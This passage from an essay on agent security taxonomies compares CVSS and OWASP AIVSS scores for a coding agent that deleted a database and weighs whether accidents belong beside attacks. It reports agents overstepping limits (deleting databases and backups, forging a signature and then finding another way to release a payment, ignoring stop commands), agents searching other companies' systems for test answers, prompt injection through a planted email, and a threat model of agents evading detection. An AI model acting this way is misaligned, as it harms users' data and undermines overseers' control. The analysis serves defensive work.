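| Integrity | How badly data was altered or destroyed | High |
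| Availability | How far people lost access | High |

CVSS also has three metrics for damage to other systems. If only the agent counts as the vulnerable system, the lost data falls under those metrics instead, and the score may change. The same question of where to draw the system's boundary made Microsoft's storage agent hard to classify.

The scorer can't leave the first five metrics blank, so the only way to get a score is to imagine an attacker. Even with low complexity, no special requirements and no user interaction assumed throughout, the score for the same emptied database depends on who that attacker is. It is 8.8 (high) for a stranger on the internet with no account, 7.2 (high) for an ordinary user with an account, and 6.9 (medium) for someone on the same local network with administrator-level privileges.

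One can reasonably defend this procedure because CVSS rates flaws, not events, and the agent's permission to delete is a flaw that an attacker could use. The scorer can ask who could trigger the deletion on purpose and score that attack. But the score doesn't measure how often the agent will delete a database unprompted. An agent that does so once in ten tasks and one that does so once in a million could get the same base score. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, notes that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

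### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has a scoring system of its own for agents, called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19. It starts from the CVSS base score, which means that the scorer still has to imagine an attacker. It then adds an "uplift" for features of the agent that could make the damage worse:

*uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T*

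*AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* reflects whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and *M* is lower if the operator has effective safeguards.

For the coding agent, full marks seem right for autonomy, powerful tools, control by natural language, unpredictable behavior and the ability to write and run code. Suppose that it also uses some information about its surroundings, keeps partial logs and remembers only the current session, which earns half marks on three more factors. It has a fixed account and works alone, so the last two factors are zero, and *F* is 6.5. With no safeguards, *M* is 1. If the imagined attacker is an ordinary user and *T* has its default value of 0.97, the uplift is

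(10 − 7.2) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 1.77,

and the final score is 9.0, which is critical.

| Imagined attacker | CVSS | AIVSS, default *T* (0.97) | AIVSS, no known exploit (*T* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the internet | 8.8 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary user | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Privileged person on the local network | 6.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 |

The choice of imagined attacker matters less than it did under CVSS, because the uplift is larger when the base score is lower. But that choice alone can still move the flaw between high and critical. OWASP advises users to ignore small differences within a severity band but to act on differences that cross a boundary, as this one does.

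The last column shows a worse problem for accidents. OWASP reserves the value 0.5 for a flaw with no known exploit, which it calls a "theoretical vulnerability only". The coding agent has already destroyed a database, but nobody has exploited the flaw, so applying the definition literally would lower the score as though the harm were hypothetical. A scorer can avoid this by keeping the default, but OWASP set the default high partly because attackers can quickly turn a demonstration into a real attack, which doesn't apply to an accident.

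OWASP's document includes accidents under the heading "Example Attack Scenarios". In one, an agent interprets a request to clear a cache as an order to delete the root directory, which holds everything on the machine. OWASP attributes this to either a misinterpretation or a prompt injection. In another, a trading agent misreads a prompt and makes unauthorized trades, and staff have to disconnect it from the network because it ignores commands to stop.

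OWASP doesn't score those two. Of the ten scenarios it does score, eight involve an attacker or malware. The other two show how scoring can introduce an attacker. In one, poor programming lets an agent keep administrator credentials from an earlier session, and the agent uses them in its work. The description mentions no attacker, but the explanation of the score gives the privileges "the attacker" would need. In the other, a programming flaw leaves gaps in agents' logs. OWASP fills in the privileges metric by noting that a standard user can trigger the unlogged actions, and the score rises from 5.3 to 8.3.

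Putting an ordinary user in the attacker's place is the most sensible workaround for the deleted database too, because an honest user set the task that led to the deletion. This substitution makes scores more consistent, but it doesn't measure how often the agent fails. OWASP recognizes that agents' unpredictability calls for a shift from "exploitability" to "probability". But unpredictability is only one of ten factors in the formula, and an agent that rarely makes a mistake can get the same mark as one that often does.

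AIVSS is more useful for deciding what to change. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the technical flaw. For the coding agent, a reliable safeguard against deleting live data could reduce *M* to 0.67 and the score from 9.0 to 6.0.

### What a missing CVE number means

Incident lists often include CVE numbers, but a missing number doesn't mean there was no attacker. The breach of Mexican government agencies in OWASP's first-quarter round-up shows why an attack may have no number. The attackers, who exposed about 150 gigabytes of data according to SC Media, used Claude and ChatGPT as tools, which doesn't require a flaw in either model that a CVE record could describe. Any flaws in the agencies' own private software would also fall outside the CVE programme's normal scope.

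Fraud is another example. A round-up from OWASP (2025) lists a scam that used deepfake voices against banking systems. A criminal who fools an employee with an imitated voice may not exploit a flaw in any product.

A CVE number doesn't prove that an attack happened, because OWASP's round-ups also include flaws that researchers found. Counting the incidents that have CVE numbers therefore can't show how many involved attackers.

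After an accident, customers need information that a CVE number and a severity score don't provide. A supplier could publish the model version, the request, the agent's permissions and how often the failure recurred in replays. Another shop with the same setup would learn more about its own risk from a report that the agent deleted the live table in 14 of 20 replays, as in the shop's invented experiment, than from a score of 7.2.

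## Should a security taxonomy include failures without an attacker?

The standard severity score requires an imagined attacker, so some people would conclude that accidents don't belong in a security taxonomy. Leveson (2020), an MIT engineer who specializes in system safety, argues that people can define terms however they like and should choose the definition that helps most in solving the problem. Her own definition combines safety and security.

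A catalogue of attacks such as ATLAS can reasonably omit accidents, because its users want to know what attackers do. The question is harder for broader lists, such as Microsoft's taxonomy and OWASP's two Top 10 lists, because a company may use one as its main guide to what can go wrong with an agent.

### The case for including them

One argument for including these failures is that they do the same damage as attacks. NIST took this view when it counted harm by uncompromised models among the security risks of agents. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, lists "rogue action" first among four main security concerns in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), and defines the term to include unintended behavior.

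When incident rules don't cover harm by an agent without an attacker, an organisation can be unsure what to report. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarizes more than 80 comments on NIST's request. It reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both said the incident definitions in US federal security law and NIST's incident guide don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm.

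But equal damage doesn't make two problems alike. A flood in the server room could also destroy the shop's customer table, and nobody would hire a penetration tester to prevent it. Lin and colleagues make the same point with their example of the corrupted message. Equal damage alone is therefore not enough reason to include failures without an attacker in a security taxonomy. The case for including agent failures is stronger than the case for including floods, though, because agents do their damage through accounts and permissions that security staff already manage.

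A second argument is that responders often don't know the cause when they start work, as Hugging Face and Alibaba found. Even Lin and colleagues, who put accidents under safety, want monitoring that looks for both dangerous malfunctions and signs of compromise. A critic can answer that this justifies a shared alarm and first response, but not a shared list of threats, because a designer drawing up a threat model has no incident to respond to and can consider attacks and accidents separately. That seems right, so the argument strongly supports including accidents in incident records but gives little reason to include them in threat models.

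Third, a weakness that causes accidents may later be useful to an attacker. Suppose a certain phrase makes agents delete the wrong table, and honest users type it in one task out of a million. A company whose agents do 10,000 tasks a day would lose a table about every 100 days. An attacker who discovered the phrase could cause the loss on the first try. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of research on validating agents, similarly treats agents' exploitation of loopholes in vague objectives as a precursor both to failing to stop safely and to bypassing security policies.

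However, a list of attacks can already include any failure that an attacker can trigger. The argument gives no reason to include failures that no outsider can trigger, such as a coding agent's random mistakes. It matters in practice because the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in advance. A developer who sees an agent delete the wrong table can rarely prove that an attacker's email couldn't make it happen again.

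### Which controls work whatever the cause?

The fourth argument for inclusion is that the same limits contain failures with and without an attacker. Steve Wilson relied on this argument in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, calling for limits on what AI can access, decide and do, whether it fails or is fooled. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that a company can't guarantee that nobody will fool its model. He said the company can still set firm limits on what the model is permitted to do afterwards, even though the model's behavior is probabilistic.

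The shop's two deletions provide a test of this argument, one control at a time.

| Control | Monday: planted email | Thursday: misread request | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion | Doesn't help if the task needs the dangerous permission |
| Isolation from live data | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion | Many agents have to work on live data |
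| Separate backups | Restore the table | Restore the table | Can't make leaked data secret again |
| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Prevents the deletion if the reviewer is alert | The same | Reviewers get tired |
| Input filtering | May catch the instruction | No effect | Attackers adapt to the filter |
| Authentication | Stops an outsider from posing as an employee | No effect | Real employees also give dangerous instructions |
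| Source verification | May mark the email as untrusted | No effect | A trusted source can be wrong |
| Clearer requests | No effect | Remove the ambiguity | Nobody can spell out every limit |
| Training to ask when unsure | Little effect | May prompt a question | The model may be confident and wrong |
| Reliability testing | Little effect | May reveal the error beforehand | Rare errors need many tests |

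The first four controls work whatever the cause, and they overlap heavily with what experts recommend. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters to NIST most often recommended a set of controls made up of least privilege, isolation and oversight of running agents. Several companies also wanted people to approve consequential actions. Docusign gave the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint, which could result from a trick or a misunderstanding.

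Controls in this group may still need to be stronger against an attacker. To protect backups from a slip, the shop only has to store them where the deletion won't reach. An attacker may go looking for them, so the shop also has to keep the agent from obtaining credentials that can delete them. But the agent that deleted backups to save money also went looking for them, with no attacker involved, so a goal-seeking agent can be reason enough for the stronger protection.

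Filtering, authentication and source verification do little against the agent's own errors. Microsoft recommends checking plugin signatures and giving agents identities that other agents can verify cryptographically. On Thursday a real employee sent the request to a genuine agent, which used a genuine tool, so all of those checks would have passed. There are exceptions. In a simulated company, Ma and colleagues stopped accidental disclosures by passing along the questioner's permissions. This worked by limiting what the specialist agent could reveal, not by exposing an impostor.

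Measures against one kind of failure can make the other worse. Qi and colleagues describe evidence that adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand hostile inputs, can reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones. The research they cite predates today's agents, so the effect may be smaller now. If the effect persists, a shop that chose its model only for resistance to attack could get fewer deletions like Monday's but more like Thursday's.

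The shared-controls argument therefore works for limiting damage but not for preventing the original error. It supports putting both causes in an entry about excessive permissions, but gives much less support for merging prompt injection with misinterpretation, because developers have to fix different things to prevent each one.

### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* gives developers a common way to enforce limits while an agent is running. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation. ACS defines how a platform that runs agents exposes hooks, points where other software can step in, and how that software uses them to enforce policies. A company can then use the same policy with agents built on different frameworks. According to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime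 Governance of AI Agents*, a reposted press release, the specification is open source and no single company controls it.

The hooks work the same way whatever causes a failure, but a company's policies may cover only some causes. A rule against deleting rows from `customers` would have saved the table on both days, while a rule that blocks suspicious emails would have helped only on Monday. ACS also aims to make agents traceable, so that their owners can see what an agent did and why. That would help an investigator tell an attack from a malfunction.

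A company that adopts ACS still has to write the rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) studies guardrails that enforce fixed rules in code instead of leaving the decision to a model, and finds that they don't make agents for specialized domains less useful. The paper notes that "security" conventionally implies an adversary, but it deliberately doesn't use that definition to choose which requirements to study.

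Larry Maccherone thinks the cure for excessive agency is more agency, and he expects the industry to take containment too far. He told ReversingLabs that security professionals who hear the advice to contain agents will add another gate or approval step. Unlike ordinary software, an agent produces new behavior each time it runs, and he argues that nobody can approve that behavior in advance. He would rather see systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt, much as site reliability engineers keep large online services running.

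A rule about deletions avoids part of this objection because it only has to detect the command that reaches the database, not predict the agent's plan. Feedback would also have come too late for PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds. But Maccherone's approach suits the fund agent better, because each trade is permissible and only the pattern is wrong. Reliability engineers also deal with failures of every kind, so his alternative hardly supports ignoring accidents.

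### The case for leaving them out

The most serious objection to inclusion is that an adversary adapts and an accident doesn't. Qi and colleagues treat the adversary as the traditional mark of security work and explain how its presence changes the mathematics. Let *L*(*f*, *x*) be the harm that system *f* does in situation *x*. Someone working on accidents usually tries to minimize the average harm,

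E[*L*(*f*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from the situations the system normally meets.

Someone defending against an attacker tries to minimize the worst harm,

max *L*(*f*, *x*), over every *x* that the attacker can bring about.

These goals require different tests. If the shop tries 1,000 typical requests and sees no wrongful deletion, it can be 95% confident that the true rate for such requests is below about 0.3%. That helps it estimate the risk of failures like Thursday's, but is almost no help with failures like Monday's, because an attacker doesn't choose emails at random. Qi and colleagues note that security researchers often dismiss a defence once a single adaptive attack gets past it. A defence against accidents is still worth having if it prevents most of them.

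Researchers also tend to study one kind of failure or the other. *Beyond Component Testing* groups 61 papers under safety. Of these, 29 concern adversarial security, 23 concern functional safety (preventing dangerous malfunctions), and only nine contribute to both. The survey warns that covering one area does not cover the other.

That warning can also support including accidents. The different methods needed for attacks and accidents are a reason to run two sets of tests, and a company is more likely to run only one if the taxonomy omits accidents. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 test cases all put an attacker's instruction in a tool's response. An agent could pass every case and still misread an honest request. Their registry contains 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered, 87 of which caused actual harm.

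The premise that only adversaries adapt is also doubtful for capable agents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, told NIST that a misaligned agent could become a "synthetic insider threat". Such an agent has legitimate access and could gather data, credentials and influence through small, individually permitted steps. The institute argues that the strategic reasoning that makes an agent useful could also help it avoid detection.

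The institute presents this partly as a theoretical possibility, but agents have already shown simpler forms of adaptation. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, an agent whose forged signature failed found another way to release the payment. OpenAI's agents searched other companies' systems for test answers. In both cases an agent responded to an obstacle by looking for a way around it, though neither case shows a long-term plan to deceive. Average-case testing isn't enough for an agent that does this, even when nobody is attacking it. It remains reasonable for simple misreadings, which don't change in response to a control.

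Another complaint is that broad categories become vague. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduces a system for diagnosing unsafe behavior by agents, criticizes earlier taxonomies for mixing criteria in one flat list, so that their labels overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's "rogue action" could be criticized in the same way, since it covers unintended, harmful or policy-violating behavior, which could describe almost any failure. The only driver the forum names is prompt injection, so a developer whose agent misread a request would learn little from the entry.

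A category can include failures without an attacker and still be clear. The OWASP entry on excessive agency covers failures whatever triggers them, and it lists three root causes that a developer can check for. It is clear because it describes one weakness. "Rogue action" covers many kinds of behavior with different explanations, so it would still be vague if the forum restricted it to attacks.

A top ten also has limited space, so every new entry pushes out an old one. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling fell to last place because the risks above it had become more urgent, on what he called "a crowded list". He wasn't arguing against including accidents, but an editor could use his point to resist an entry on misread requests. The simplest answer is to widen existing entries. OWASP's excessive agency entry already covers Thursday's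 deletion, so the list doesn't need an eleventh place for it. OWASP could add an honest user's request to that entry's attack scenario in one more paragraph.

The remaining worry is that companies will relabel ordinary quality defects as security problems. Treating an agent's failure to write a good report as a security failure would waste the security team's time. The label can also have legal and commercial effects. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that even a voluntary NIST standard would become a benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. If such a standard treated every wrong output as a security failure, a small developer could face demands meant for much more serious problems.

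The security label may also affect what companies share. Qi and colleagues note that the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques than nuclear security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Similarly, a company might not disclose an accident once its lawyers have filed it as a security incident, even though other users of the same agent could learn from it.

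An editor can reduce relabelling by requiring that the harm threaten one of the three protected properties, a workable condition that NIST's request supplies. This would exclude the poor report but include the deleted table. Some cases, such as the fund agent, would remain difficult, but requiring an attacker would not make the boundary clear either, because it can take weeks to find out whether there was one.

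### Four ways to design a taxonomy

An editor who accepts some of these arguments still has to decide where accidents go. There are four main options.

| Design | Threat modelling | Testing | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude failures without an attacker | Keeps attention on what attackers want and can do, but designers need another list for accidents | Supports demanding worst-case tests, but leaves out honest requests | Makes attacks easy to count, but accidents go unrecorded or get an attack label |
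| Give them a safety column | Shows both kinds in one document, but may separate failures that share a remedy | Lets two teams divide the work, but a failure may fall between them | Separates the totals, but responders may have to choose a column too early |
| Write entries that are neutral about cause | Leads quickly to permissions and other limits, but gives less help with how a failure starts | Allows both kinds of test, but testers may run only the attack | Lets responders file an incident at once, but can't show how many were attacks |
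| Record cause as a separate attribute | Makes designers consider both causes for each entry, but takes longer | Shows which causes nobody has tested, but multiplies the tests | Allows "unknown" at first and a correction later, but needs consistent labels |

Leaving accidents out of a security taxonomy works well only if somebody else is responsible for them and uses a second list. Experience with medical devices suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. According to Qi and colleagues, manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022. Security was the neglected subject there, but a security team could just as easily neglect accidents by assuming that somebody else is handling them.

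A separate safety column at least keeps failures without an attacker in the taxonomy. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy uses this design, and NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) draws a similar line, assigning undesirable behavior such as hallucination to safety, and adversarial threats and misuse to security. NVIDIA's division is clearer than Microsoft's definition because it explicitly sorts by cause. But a hallucination that leads an agent to delete a database would count as a safety problem even if the remedy were a database permission that the security team controls, so the safety and security teams would need to read each other's columns.

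Neutral entries avoid that division, so they suit a short list meant mainly to recommend controls. They work less well for testing, because a red team that only planted hostile emails can truthfully report that it tested excessive agency. An editor could prevent this by requiring at least one test with an attacker and one without.

The fourth design builds that requirement into the taxonomy. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a later version of the diagnostic system, classifies an unsafe run by where the risk entered, how the agent failed and what harm followed. The risk can come from a user's instruction, a tool's description, stored memory or the agent's own reasoning, among other sources. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) uses six dimensions, separating what went wrong from when and where it happened, what was at risk, where a control could act, and how strong the evidence is.

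Neither set of dimensions separately records whether somebody intended the harm, and knowing where a risk entered isn't enough to determine that. In the shop's invented replay experiment, the risk entered through a supplier's guide, but the investigator still didn't know whether someone had planted the dangerous sentence or written it innocently. A taxonomy that records cause therefore needs a separate field for whether there was an attacker, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

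Such a taxonomy could have an entry for an agent that destroys data its task didn't require it to change. The entry could list planted instructions and false memories as causes that involve an attacker, and misread requests, mistaken beliefs and badly chosen goals as causes that don't. It would also note which causes each control addresses, so a designer would see that least privilege works against both kinds and that input filtering works mostly against the first.

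A tester would then plant a hostile email and, separately, look for accidents. Kumar and colleagues suggest looking for accidents by varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery. Without using a hostile message, the shop could give its agent a much longer task, add another table with a similar name, log the agent in with a more powerful account, or make the first attempt to restore a backup fail.

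When a database table disappears, the responder could mark the cause "unknown" and later correct only that field. If they instead classified the event as data poisoning and that turned out to be wrong, they would have to reclassify it and perhaps correct every total that included it.

This design takes the most effort. Ten entries with two possible causes each produce up to 20 combinations, although some will be empty because, for example, forging a message between agents is always deliberate. People will also disagree about some labels, but this may be manageable, since the two models that labelled Wang and colleagues' harmful incidents mostly agreed on whether there was an attacker. A small company could start with OWASP's neutral entries and add the extra field only to its incident records, where it takes one line.
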